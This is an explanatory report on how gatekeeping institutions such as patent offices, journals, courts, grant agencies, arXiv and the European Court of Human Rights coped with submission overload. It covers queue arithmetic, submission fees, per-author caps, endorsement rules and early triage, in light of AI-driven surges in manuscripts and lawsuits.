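# How patent offices, journals, courts and grant agencies coped with too many submissions, and what carries over to reviewing AI output

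## Four institutions and the arithmetic of overload

Patent offices, scientific journals, courts and grant agencies are gatekeeping institutions that decide which submissions receive a patent, publication, a judgment or a grant. All four rely on people who took years to train, and all four have gone through periods when work arrived faster than those people could judge it. Generative AI has brought on another such period, because it makes a passable manuscript or legal complaint easy to produce. It has also created a newer kind of review work. People who oversee AI systems have to judge alerts, transcripts and test reports, which can also arrive faster than anyone can read them.

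In this report, reviewer capacity means the number of items that qualified people can judge properly in a given time. The backlog is everything an institution has received but not yet decided.

### What comes in, and who judges it

An inventor applies to a patent office with a description of the invention and a set of claims defining what the patent would cover. An examiner, a salaried official with technical training, searches earlier patents and publications and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious. A granted patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling the invention, generally for 20 years from filing. If the examiner allows a claim to something already known, competitors pay for licences they should not need or hire lawyers to attack the patent. If the examiner wrongly refuses an application, the inventor loses the exclusive right, often after the office has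 published the application for rivals to read.

Journals rely mostly on unpaid labour. An editor reads a manuscript and either rejects it without consulting anyone (desk rejection) or sends it to outside researchers, the referees, for full review. Publication marks the work as checked and counts towards jobs and promotion. If a journal publishes an unsound paper, it may mislead everyone who builds on it. A sound paper that is rejected usually goes to another journal, which makes extra work for a second set of referees.

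Courts receive complaints, which set out one party's claim against another. Judges decide these claims, and the state enforces the result. The US federal courts take in about 300,000 new civil suits and 42,000 appeals a year, according to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. A wrong decision may make someone pay who owes nothing, or permanently leave a wronged person without a remedy. Courts also have less room to adjust than the other three institutions, because a federal court cannot refuse cases wholesale and only an act of Congress can add judges. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, contrast courts with *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions in February 2023 when AI-written stories helped push the count to five times the usual level.

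Grant agencies judge research before it is done. Panels of researchers score proposals, and officials divide a budget that is fixed for the year. Funding a weak project therefore tends to mean rejecting a stronger one. That loss is hard to see because nobody knows what the unfunded team would have discovered.

A reviewer makes a false acceptance by passing an item that should have failed, and a false rejection by turning away one that should have passed. False acceptances are often discovered later, through a lawsuit over a patent or a failed attempt to repeat an experiment. False rejections mostly stay hidden, so an institution that learns only from its visible mistakes will tend to become too strict.

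More submissions can raise the share of accepted work that is unsound, even when reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose reviewers accept 90% of sound items and 10% of unsound ones. From 1,000 submissions, of which 200 are sound, they accept 180 sound items and 80 unsound ones. If another 1,000 submissions arrive, all unsound, reviewers applying the same standard accept 180 sound items and 180 unsound ones, and the unsound share rises from 31% to 50%. This assumes they have time to maintain that standard, and they usually don't when overloaded.

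### The arithmetic of a queue

If 1,000 items arrive each month and the staff decide 950, the backlog grows by 50 a month, or 600 a year. A 5% shortfall looks small in any one month, but after five years 3,000 items are waiting, more than three months' work. Raising output to 1,000 a month would only stop the backlog from growing. The staff would have to decide 1,250 a month to clear it within a year, nearly a third more than before.

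Delays also build up before arrivals reach capacity. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who takes items in order of arrival. Items turn up at random moments and take unpredictable lengths of time, and nobody gives up waiting. In that model, with arrivals below capacity,

mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals),

where the time includes both the wait and the review itself. Multiplying that time by the arrival rate gives the average number of items in the system. With a capacity of 100 items a month:

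| Arrivals per month | Mean time in the system | Average number of items in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 months | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 months | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 months | 19 |
| 99 | 1 month | 99 |
| 100 or more | no limit | no limit |

When arrivals rise from 90 to 99, the workload rises by a tenth, but the time each item spends in the system rises tenfold. This happens because reviewers cannot save unused time for later. When few items arrive, some capacity goes to waste, and when many arrive together, they have to wait. The closer the average load is to capacity, the fewer slack periods there are for catching up.

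By the same formula, a small change can also shorten the wait considerably. At 99 arrivals a month, raising capacity from 100 decisions a month to 109 brings the mean time back down from a month to 0.1 months, and turning away nine arrivals does the same. So a modest remedy can appear very successful at an institution near its capacity but do very little at one far beyond it. With 150 arrivals a month, going from 100 decisions to 109 still leaves the backlog growing by 41 a month.

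Real institutions have many reviewers and let urgent items jump the queue. Those details change the numbers but do not remove the limit at full capacity. Arrivals and capacity also respond to the queue, which is a more serious departure from the model. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) describes a model by Bergstrom and Gross in which extra submissions strain review and make it less accurate, which encourages people to submit more. In Achim's own model, reviewers volunteer more time when they expect it to contribute more to science, so they offer less when weak papers take up more of their attention. Any institution can also shorten its queue by giving each item less thought, but it then makes more errors.

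### Earlier crises

- **1860 to 1890:** The US Supreme Court's docket grows from 310 cases to 1,816, of which only 623 are new that year, as the Supreme Court Historical Society recounts in *The Judiciary Act of 1891*.
- **1891:** Congress creates the federal courts of appeals, and filings at the Supreme Court fall by almost 40% by 1901.
- **1969:** The Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, begins asking scientists outside its own fellowship to referee papers, according to the University of St Andrews' *More submissions, more rejections*.
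- **1990:** The Society stops requiring a fellow to forward each paper; its rejection rate, historically 10–15%, reaches 30% during the decade, and its staff worry that reviewing has become unsustainable.
- **2003:** A five-year doubling of the budget of the US National Institutes of Health ends, while grant applications go on rising.
- **2009:** More than 700,000 applications await a first examination at the US patent office.

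### The surge of 2025 and 2026

Publishing has the fullest figures on the current surge. Elsevier, the largest scientific publisher, received about 3.5 million article submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, as Achim notes, while Springer Nature's rose by over 30% to 3.1 million. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before review, grew more slowly, by 14.3%. For much of the twentieth century, the number of published papers grew by about 4–6% a year. Publications and submissions are different counts, but their growth rates differ widely. A volume growing at 5% a year doubles in 14 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in under three.

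Growth then sped up at journals on ScholarOne, a widely used system for handling manuscripts. They received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with growth of 17% the year before. The figures come from *Is Growth Always Good News* by Dahl (2026), who runs ScholarOne at Silverchair. Submissions rose 81% at the smallest journals, which had fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, and 20% at those with more than 1,500. Dahl points out that this pattern would fit both low-effort AI-assisted papers aimed at the journals least able to screen them and honest growth in new fields. Some of the gap may be a statistical effect, since a journal that had a quarter with unusually few submissions in 2025 would fall into the smallest group, and its recovery would look like rapid growth.

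Editors are desk-rejecting more submissions. Between 2022 and 2025, desk rejections on the platform grew by 72% and all decisions by 43%, while the number of desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49. Together, these figures imply that acceptances rose by only about 17%. Dahl treats desk rejection as a rough proxy for quality, but an editor who cannot find referees also has reason to reject early.

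Finding referees has become much harder. Researchers accepted 43% of ScholarOne's invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), in which the standards body NISO summarizes a Silverchair study. Editors now send 4.5 invitations for each review they secure. Silverchair's *Everyone in scholarly publishing has heard the warning* reports that for every 100 invitations, editors spend a combined 407 days waiting on people who decline or never answer.

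The share of invitations that reviewers accept halved, but the number of invitations more than doubled over roughly the same years, so the number of reviews people agreed to write stayed about level or rose somewhat. The pool of reviewers also grew by 54%, so if invitations only just doubled, the average reviewer now agrees to about a third fewer reviews. AI did not start the decline. Achim cites a study of six journals in ecology and evolution where the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

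ACL Rolling Review (ARR), the shared reviewing service for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, is the clearest example of overload. It had 10,518 submissions and 8,633 reviewers in January 2026, and 17,087 submissions and 10,636 reviewers in May, according to *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026). At three reviews per paper, the average load rose from about 3.7 reviews per reviewer to 4.8. The number of area chairs, the senior researchers who supervise the reviewing, barely changed, from 1,415 to 1,424, so their average load rose from about seven papers to twelve. Some of the increase in submissions is probably seasonal, since authors time their papers for particular conferences.

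The service responded by lowering the qualifications it requires of reviewers and giving authors with several papers more reviewing to do, and the association is considering a cap on submissions. Its editors attribute the overload to too many good-faith, properly formatted papers rather than to junk, and conclude that "the community is simply too productive by present research standards". If they are right, better filters for bad work would give only limited relief.

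In the US federal courts, the mix of cases has changed much more than the total. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared civil filings, excluding prisoners' petitions, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The quarterly average rose by only 2.9%, but filings by plaintiffs without a lawyer rose by 54.7%, from 4,152 to 6,423, and their share of all filings rose from 11.33% to 16.94%. These cases take more of a judge's attention, because the judge must read an amateur's complaint charitably and often explain procedure. Each case also contains more to read. Shah and Levy counted the docket entries that self-represented cases generated in their first 180 days and found that the total per court had risen by 158% by the second quarter of 2025. Cases were not yet taking longer to finish.

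Neither study proves that AI caused the rise. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points to consumer debt and defaults as another possible cause. He notes that self-represented filings also grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. That rise was far smaller, and Cohen-Sasson finds that the recent one is accelerating, as one would expect if the cause were a technology that is still spreading. AI is the likelier main cause, though nobody has measured how much of the rise it accounts for.

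Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that Stanford researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. The count leaves out debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings, so the researchers calibrated their estimate against filings in which judges had caught invented citations and against filings from before ChatGPT. "More than a third" is therefore the best figure available for a state court, though it is probably low.

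### Families of response

Institutions short of reviewers have tried to slow arrivals, to raise capacity, or to change what they have to decide in the first place. Their methods fall into nine families:

1. Limiting who may submit and how much, through sponsors, fees and quotas.
2. Taking a quick first look, so that only some items get full review.
3. Adding reviewers, or handing part of the work to staff.
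4. Spending less time on each item.
5. Deciding a few cases and applying the result to many others.
6. Making the people who submit work review the work of others.
7. Letting items through and examining only those that someone later challenges or uses.
8. Drawing lots among candidates too close to rank.
9. Using machines as first readers and checkers.

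## Limiting who may submit and how much: sponsors, fees and quotas

An institution that receives more submissions than it can decide can try to receive fewer. It can require an established person to vouch for each submitter, charge for each submission, or cap how many items one person may send. These limits shift some of the sorting to sponsors and authors without changing how reviewers judge what arrives. Sponsors and authors often know the work better than a reviewer could after two hours with it, but they also have interests of their own.

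### Sponsors

Until 1990, the Royal Society considered a paper only if one of its fellows forwarded it. The fellow acted as a first reader, and if he or she declined to forward a weak paper, the Society recorded no rejection. That helps explain why the Society's rejection rate rose from 10–15% to 30% in the decade after it dropped the rule. Research was growing anyway, so the rule change probably explains only part of the rise.

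The old rule also caused false rejections that did not appear in any statistics. A researcher who didn't know a fellow had a harder time getting a paper considered, however good it was.

In 2026 the preprint server arXiv, whose volunteer moderators check papers for basic scholarly standards but do not referee them, tightened its endorsement rule, a lighter form of sponsorship. Since 21 January, anyone posting for the first time in a subject section has needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. An email address at a reputable institution used to be enough (Library Learning Space, 2026). Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said AI had generated a large fraction of the fraudulent submissions, and that arXiv mostly wanted to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish.

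An endorser does much less than a fellow did. arXiv expects endorsers to know the applicant or look at the paper, but not to check the results. Endorsement also applies to the author, who can then keep posting in that section without asking again. This makes it poorly suited to the current surge. Monthly submissions almost doubled between September 2024 and September 2026, from 20,569 to 40,363, and arXiv's notice *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes a sharp increase in submissions per author.

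Much tighter limits on who may submit do seem to hold volume down. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, compared arXiv's economics papers with the working papers of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US organization that publishes only its own affiliates. In the year to June 2026, arXiv's economics postings grew by about a third, while the Bureau's series stayed roughly flat. The affiliates could use the same AI tools as everyone else, so either they wrote no more than before or they posted the extra papers elsewhere. But the Bureau keeps its series small by excluding most of the world's economists, and few journals or agencies could do that.

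### Submission fees

Fourie also surveyed what economics journals charge. He took the top 500 journals that accept unsolicited papers from a citation-based ranking by RePEc, an online index of economics research. He had AI search agents look up each journal's charges in July 2026, and checked the doubtful cases and a small sample by hand. Of the 500, 113 (22.6%) charge for each submission. Among the top 50 journals, 34 (68%) charge, compared with one (2%) of the bottom 50. The median fee is $143. Among 29 journals that charged in the same currency in both 2019 and 2026, 23 had raised the fee and one had lowered it. The count of free journals is less certain than the count of journals that charge, because for 337 journals the only evidence is that the search found no charge.

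Whether a fee deters an author depends on what an attempt at that journal is worth. A rejected paper can go to the next journal down, so an author gains from acceptance only the difference between publishing in the first journal and taking the paper to the next one. Waiting for a decision reduces that gain. If one leaves out the discounting of future benefits, Fourie's expression becomes

value of an attempt = chance of acceptance × (value of publishing here − value of trying the next journal) − cost of waiting,

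and the author submits if this is at least as large as the fee. Suppose publishing in this journal is worth $10,000 more than trying the next one, and the author sees a 10% chance of acceptance. The attempt is worth $1,000 before the wait. If a six-month wait costs the author $600, a fee of $300 will not deter the submission and a fee of $500 will.

Delay therefore deters submissions, as a fee does. A slow journal can hold its queue at a given length with a smaller fee than a fast journal would need, and a journal that charges nothing may still turn many authors away by making them wait.

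A fee can shorten one journal's queue without reducing the total amount of reviewing. Suppose it deters 100 authors from submitting to a journal that would have sent half of their papers to three referees each. That journal needs 150 fewer reports. But if all 100 authors submit to another journal that handles papers the same way, that journal needs 150 more. Fourie concludes that a fee cuts total reviewing only if authors give up, try fewer journals, or move to journals that need fewer reports per paper.

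The possible saving depends on how persistent authors are. In a chain of at most five journals, if half of the papers go on to another journal after each attempt, a paper is submitted 1.94 times on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16). If every paper goes on, the average is five. Nobody has yet measured what authors do after a fee turns them away. Fourie suggests comparing journals' records from before and after a fee change to see how many papers arrived, how many referee reports they used and where the rejected papers reappeared.

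The fees could pay for reviewing, though not much per report. A journal that needs 1.5 reports per submission, as in the example, could pay referees about $95 a report if it passed on all of a $143 fee. Only ten of the journals in the census report paying referees in any form.

Fees also select for the authors who most want to submit, who may not have the best papers. A researcher with a grant and a promotion case coming up may pay to submit a paper that is unlikely to be accepted, while someone with neither holds back a stronger one. Fourie cites Oldford, Fiset and Armenakyan (2023), who found that submission fees narrowed the options of accounting and finance authors with fewer resources. Waivers help, and 88 journals in the census offer them to authors in low-income countries. But waivers also bring back some of the submissions the fee deterred, so a journal has to set the fee and the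 waiver together.

### Caps per person

Caps have spread quickly. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) limits each investigator to six applications a year, after seeing evidence of more than 40 from one investigator. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* (2026) sets two limits for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). No author may appear on more than 20 papers, and authors who have never published at a major conference in the field may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for ICLR. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) lists several journals with caps, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) adds CVPR, a computer vision conference.

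| Institution | What people submit | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | Grant applications | 6 a year |
| arXiv | Preprints | 2 a month, with no more than 3 active at once |
| ICLR 2027 | Conference papers | 20, plus the rule for new authors |
| CVPR 2027 | Conference papers | 25 |
| *The Accounting Review* | Journal articles | 8 first-round submissions in any 24 months |
| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART) | Journal articles | 3 a year from January 2027, with no more than 2 desk rejections |
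| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) | Journal articles | An annual quota, with a formula for co-authored papers |

Some of these limits are much stricter than others. An author could post 24 papers a year on arXiv but send only three to JPART. TMLR introduced its quota on 1 July 2026 after submissions tripled in a year, with many people sending four to six papers within a week or two.

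arXiv's limit of two a month took effect on 1 October 2026 for all submitters and all subjects, as Boboris states. arXiv already limited submission rates before then, but left it to moderators to decide whom to slow down, according to Gault (2026). Boboris explains that this discretion worked while there was an obvious practical limit to how many papers a person could write. With AI that limit has become unclear, and arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it works out a new standard and improves its moderation tools. A rejected paper still uses up one of the two places, notes 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, because a moderator has to spend time on it either way.

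arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of its author cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, while average growth over the previous two years had been about 2.8% a month. One month proves little, since submissions vary with the season, but there are good reasons not to expect a large fall. Most authors probably never reached two papers a month, and the cap doesn't limit the number of authors. It also counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out when arXiv announced the cap.

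The total number of submissions may also be the wrong measure of the cap's effect. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which delays other people's papers by days or weeks. If he is right, the cap could save moderators much work while barely changing the total. arXiv would need to publish moderators' hours or waiting times to show this effect.

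### Comparing a quota with a fee

*California Management Review* had caps, found them insufficient and added a submission fee in September 2026. Lawford built a model to find out whether caps or fees give reviewers better papers when both lead to the same amount of reviewing. Suppose every author has ten candidate papers, the value of each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and reviewers have time for an average of two papers per author.

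Under a quota of two, all authors submit their two best papers. The best of ten such papers is worth 10/11 on average, or 0.909, and the second best 9/11, or 0.818. The mean value of a submitted paper is therefore

(0.909 + 0.818) / 2 = 0.864.

Under a fee, authors submit every paper that is worth the cost to them. If they all respond alike, the fee that brings in two papers per author is the one that stops people submitting anything worth less than 0.8, because a fifth of all papers lie above that line. The submitted papers are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, so their mean value is

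(0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.900.

The fee works better than the quota because some authors have better batches of papers than others. Only about 30% of authors have exactly two papers above 0.8. Around 38% have one or none, and under the quota they fill their remaining places with weaker papers. The other 32% have three or more, and the quota makes them hold good papers back.

That advantage can disappear if the same fee deters some authors more than others. Suppose half of the authors have generous budgets and submit anything worth more than 0.65, while the other half pay the fee themselves and submit only papers worth more than 0.95. Reviewers still receive two papers per author on average, but the well-funded authors submit 3.5 each, with a mean value of 0.825, and the others submit half a paper each, with a mean of 0.975. The overall mean falls to 0.844, below the quota's 0.864, because the well-funded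 authors submit papers worth 0.7 while the others don't submit papers worth 0.9.

Lawford derives the point at which the quota catches up. With M candidate papers and K places per author, the quota does at least as well when

variance of the authors' cut-offs + 2 × covariance of cut-off and general quality ≥ K(M − K) / (M²(M + 1)).

An author's cut-off is the value below which the fee stops that author from submitting, measured against the author's own range of papers. General quality is how good the author's papers are as a group. With ten papers and two places, the right-hand side is 0.0145. If cut-offs are unrelated to general quality, the quota does better than the fee once the standard deviation of the cut-offs exceeds 0.12. In the simplest version of the model, this requires sensitivity to the fee to have a standard deviation of only about 15% of its average, which seems likely given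 how unequal research budgets are. Smaller differences in sensitivity are enough if the authors with the best work are also the most sensitive to the fee, but larger ones are needed if they are the least sensitive.

When manuscripts are easy to produce, the case for a quota is stronger in one respect. As authors have more candidate papers to choose from, the fee has to rise to keep the number reviewed the same, and eventually it prices some authors out. Lawford gives an example with room to review two papers per author, in which half of the authors are 1.5 times as sensitive to the fee as the rest. Once everyone has 12 candidate papers, the more sensitive half submit nothing and the others submit four each. The mean value of the submitted papers is then 0.833, compared with 0.885 under a quota. The fee excludes the more sensitive half completely only because a paper's value has a maximum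 in this example. Without one, even the most sensitive authors would occasionally write a paper worth the fee.

A quota also lets authors who write more papers be more selective about which they submit. With a quota of two, the mean value of an author's best two papers rises from 0.864 with ten candidates to 0.929 with 20, as long as the new papers are as good on average as the old ones. If the additional papers are all weak, authors submit the same two as before and reviewers see no difference. Lawford stresses, however, that neither a quota nor a fee controls how many people submit, so total submissions can keep rising under both.

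### Newcomers, borrowed names and caps that rarely bind

The most common worry about entry limits is that they shut out people without a record. ICLR's chairs reply that their limit still lets new authors submit a paper, and that it is meant to give every paper a fair review. To explain why they singled out this group, they report that about 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the list of reviewers. The conference desk-rejected a quarter of those papers, and it accepted the ones that reached full review at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Roughly 40% of the papers with no author on the list had authors who had submitted several such papers. The rule could therefore have affected about 8% of all submissions, and it would have blocked fewer than that, since each author could still submit one. The chairs expect the numbers to be much higher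 for 2027.

The ICLR chairs concede that some good researchers will lose out. An established scientist from another field may have published only in venues ICLR does not count, and a junior researcher may have several good papers still unpublished after poor reviews elsewhere. The chairs judge these harms to be smaller than the burden on everyone else if nothing changes.

Arbuzov and colleagues are less convinced, and favour having submitters help to rank one another's work instead. They simulated several limits in a model of conference reviewing, calibrated to two experiments in which separate committees at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, judged the same papers. The table shows their results for ICLR's rule, for a stricter rule requiring every paper to have an author with a past acceptance, and for a limit of two papers per lead author. "Best papers" are the top 3% of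 all papers written, and "newest authors" are those who entered in the latest round.

| Limit | Papers blocked | Reviewing time saved | Best papers accepted | Blocked papers led by newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 91% | – |
| ICLR's rule for new authors | 3.6% | about 4% | 89% | 76% |
| Past acceptance required | 10% | 10% | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 24% | 24% | 89% | 29% |

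Both rules based on past acceptance fall far more heavily on the newest authors, who make up 29% of everyone in the model, than on others. The blocked papers are about as good as the admitted ones. A past acceptance is a weak sign of ability because the same unreliable reviewing produced it, and authors who have one are better than the rest by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

Part of that result comes from the simulation's assumption that newcomers have the same range of ability as everyone else. At the real conference, papers without a qualified author did much worse, even though reviewers could not see who had written them. ICLR's rule therefore probably blocks weaker papers than it does in the simulation. The small saving in time is more believable, since it fits the conference's figures.

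Gift authorship is a more practical problem. A newcomer with five papers can get round the rule by adding a qualified reviewer's name to four of them, and the chairs acknowledge that this gives reviewers a reason to offer their names for work they did not do. The chairs say they are watching for such arrangements, ask people to report them, and trust senior researchers to refuse. They also introduced the 20-paper cap partly to stop anyone doing this on a very large scale. A willing reviewer can still lend their name to as many as 20 papers, so the rule depends heavily on the honesty of people who would gain by breaking it.

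The cap affects almost nobody. Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers to ICLR the year before, and none had more than 20 accepted. The chairs agree that 20 is far too many for one person to contribute to meaningfully. They set the number high because junior researchers in large groups often cannot control which papers their supervisor joins as a co-author, and a tight cap at short notice could have put them at risk. Such a cap can stop one person from submitting a huge number of papers, but it will do little about a general rise in submissions. Submissions to ICLR 2027 still looked set to exceed 60,000, according to Arbuzov and colleagues, about twice as many as NeurIPS received in 2026.

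A cap tight enough to noticeably reduce reviewing also keeps out some good work. When the simulation limited each lead author to two papers, authors tended to drop their weaker ones, and reviewers had a quarter less to read. But about 6% of the best papers went unsubmitted, because prolific authors sometimes had a third that was also excellent. Lawford's model likewise predicts that a quota can raise the average value of what reviewers read while keeping out some of the very best work.

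### Conditions for entry limits to work

Sponsorship and quotas require the institution to identify submitters, because people can get around a cap by opening second accounts or submitting through friends. Fees depend less on identification, since someone with ten accounts still pays ten times. Quotas also need a rule for whose allowance a paper uses up. JPART counts a paper against every listed author, which prevents co-authors from taking turns but makes each collaboration use more of their combined allowance. Lawford points out that counting a paper in full against every co-author may discourage people from working together, which is the problem that TMLR's formula tries to solve.

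The limit also has to make the author or sponsor give up or risk something at the moment of submission. Fourie shows that a fee due only on acceptance is a weak deterrent. An author with a 1% chance of acceptance would expect to pay only $10 of a $1,000 charge, and would submit whenever publication was worth more than the charge, unless the wait put them off. Refunding the fee after a desk rejection is similarly flawed, because the largest expected discount goes to authors who expect to be desk-rejected. With a quota, an author who submits one paper gives up the chance to submit another. Authors with fewer papers than places lose nothing, and those who can send the surplus to an institution without a cap lose little. A sponsor has to risk some reputation or privilege. For example, arXiv can suspend a person's right to endorse.

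Finally, authors must be able to tell their better work from their worse. They seem much better at this than at predicting whether a paper will be accepted. Lawford cites a survey at a large computer science conference in which the median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance, when about 25% of papers got in. He also cites a study at the International Conference on Machine Learning in which authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. This favours quotas over fees, because a quota only requires authors to rank their papers, while under fees the most overconfident authors submit too much. If authors' rankings were random, a quota would still reduce the number of submissions, but the papers submitted would be no better on average than those left out.

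## A quick first look before full review

An institution can also take in every submission and have someone read each one briefly. The reader rejects those that plainly cannot succeed and sends the rest to full review. This is a form of triage, which means sorting items quickly to decide how much review each one gets.

If a first look takes a twentieth as long as a full review, it saves work once it removes more than a twentieth of the items. In the earlier example of 1,000 submissions, reviewers accept 180 of the 200 sound items and 80 of the 800 unsound ones. If a first reader rejects 60% of the unsound items and 5% of the sound ones, only 510 items reach full review, and the total work, including the first looks, falls by 44%. Reviewers then accept 171 sound items, nine fewer than before. If they and the first reader make their mistakes independently, they also accept 32 unsound items,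 and the unsound share of accepted items drops from 31% to 16%. But if the first reader catches only unsound items that reviewers would have caught anyway, all 80 still get through.

### How the European Court of Human Rights filters applications

The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints that a Council of Europe member state has violated someone's rights. Applicants must try their national courts first. The Strasbourg court's backlog reached 160,000 applications in 2011, according to *ECtHR*, a note in the European criminal law journal eucrim.

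Most applications fail at the first stage. *The single judge and the single-sentence motivation (1)* (Brems, 2024) reports that the Court found 25,557 applications inadmissible in 2023, or 67% of those it decided. Some are inadmissible because the applicant filed too late or skipped a national appeal. Others are rejected on their substance as "manifestly ill-founded", which means the facts do not appear to show any violation.

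Until 2010, three judges had to agree unanimously to reject an application. Protocol 14, an amendment to the European Convention on Human Rights that took effect on 1 June 2010, lets one judge do it. Two accounts from inside the Court, the Council of Europe's *Compilation of presentations of speakers in the exchange of views* (2026) and the European Court of Human Rights' *Q&A with President Guyomar and Registrar Tsirli*, describe the current procedure:

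1. Staff check that the application form is complete.
2. A lawyer in the registry, the Court's permanent staff, decides whether the case looks like one for a single judge, a committee of three or a chamber of seven.
3. If it looks plainly inadmissible, the lawyer goes through it complaint by complaint and drafts a rejection, which colleagues check.
4. A judge from a different country than the one accused accepts the draft or refers the case to a panel.
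5. The applicant receives a short decision and a covering letter, on average three to six months after registration, and cannot appeal.

The judges cannot spend long on each case. Twenty single judges issued 30,779 decisions in the first nine months of 2011, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Protocol 14* (2012). That is about eight per judge per working day, which allows at most about an hour for each. The judges also had other duties, and the registry's lawyers did most of the reading.

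The backlog shrank quickly. *The Interlaken Process and the Court* (2015) reports that the Court decided 86,063 applications in 2014 and ended the year with 69,900 pending. Single judges decided 78,660 of them, and the number of applications waiting for a single judge had fallen from over 101,000 in September 2011 to 8,200. That drop of about 93,000 accounts for the whole fall in the backlog, since the number of other cases stayed at roughly 60,000.

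In 2008 a Council of Europe document put the likely gain from single judges and a simpler procedure for repetitive cases at 20–25%, but in 2012 alone the Court disposed of 68% more cases than the year before. Protocol 14 does not account for the whole increase, because in 2011 the registry also set up a special section to filter applications from the five countries with the most cases. Using one judge instead of three for each rejection would have achieved little if the lawyers had not drafted rejections fast enough to keep that judge busy.

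### Rejecting incomplete forms

In January 2014 the Court tightened Rule 47, which sets out what a valid application must contain. Applicants have to complete every field of the Court's own form, sign it and attach the decisions they are complaining about. Senior registry lawyers reject applications that don't meet these requirements, usually before any judge sees the case. Of the 52,758 applications that arrived that year, 12,191 (23%) didn't meet them.

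This check needs very little legal judgment, and applicants can often repair the fault. Many sent in a corrected form. The danger is missing the deadline, which was six months after the final national decision and is now four. Since 2014 an application has had to be complete to meet the deadline, so someone who files an incomplete form in the last week may permanently lose the chance to have the case heard. The Court saw no increase in rejections for lateness, which made up 8% of inadmissible cases in 2014, compared with 9–12% in earlier years. But the 2014 figure leaves out people who gave up after the first refusal.

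Rule 47 also helped against a deliberate attempt to overload the Court. In 2021 a French campaigner against Covid health passes set up a website that generated nearly identical applications, and almost 18,000 people sent one in. The Court rejected the campaigner's own case as an abuse of the right to apply. Most of the others never submitted a valid form, so the registry did not register their cases. Hasan Bakırcı, a senior registry official, concludes in the Council of Europe compilation that these applicants had wanted to disrupt the Court rather than obtain a remedy. But some may have given up once the leading case failed.

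The Court plans to launch an online form in 2027 that applicants cannot submit until it is complete. This should prevent many accidental failures, but it will also make valid forms easier to produce in bulk.

### Did the stronger cases move faster?

In 2005, Luzius Wildhaber, then president of the European Court of Human Rights, warned that the Court could drive up its statistics only by concentrating on easy, inadmissible applications at the expense of complex ones with merit (quoted in Lambert Abdelgawad, 2017, *Measuring The Judicial Performance Of The European Court Of Human Rights*). Supporters of early rejection expect the opposite, that it will free reviewers for the work that deserves their attention.

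The first results seemed to support him. Corrie reports in *European Court of Human Rights* that in 2012 dismissals rose by 70%, while applications that ended in a judgment rose by 11%, to 1,678. The Court's figures for 2014 show the same split in more detail. They count a case as overdue if the Court takes more than a year to put it to the government, or more than two further years to decide it.

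| Kind of case | Pending, start of 2014 | Pending, end of 2014 | Overdue, start of 2014 | Overdue, end of 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority (urgent, far-reaching or about core rights) | 7,368 | 7,386 | 3,051 | 3,539 |
| Ordinary, possibly well-founded | 17,535 | 18,536 | 12,799 | 14,248 |
| Repetitive | 47,960 | 35,384 | 28,268 | 18,692 |
| Mostly for a single judge | 26,712 | 8,325 | 20,440 | 3,927 |

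The Court disposed of just over 600 ordinary cases that year. At that rate, the 18,536 still waiting represented about 30 years' work.

These figures do not prove that early rejection slowed down the ordinary cases. The Court was also short of money and decided 30% more priority cases in 2014 than in 2013, both of which could also have slowed them. If three judges had still been signing every rejection, they would have had even less time for other cases. But the time saved did not automatically go to ordinary cases. The Court estimated that it needed 40 extra lawyers for eight years to clear its overdue cases. In 2021, long after it had cleared the single-judge backlog, it still had 17,800 ordinary cases, which took five to six years on average.

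Lambert Abdelgawad also notes that judgments fell from 1,625 in 2009 to 823 in 2015. That comparison exaggerates the decline in output, because one judgment can settle many applications. The Court delivered 914 judgments in 2025, which settled about 7,000 applications, according to the Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report* (2026). In 2014, judgments settled 2,388 applications.

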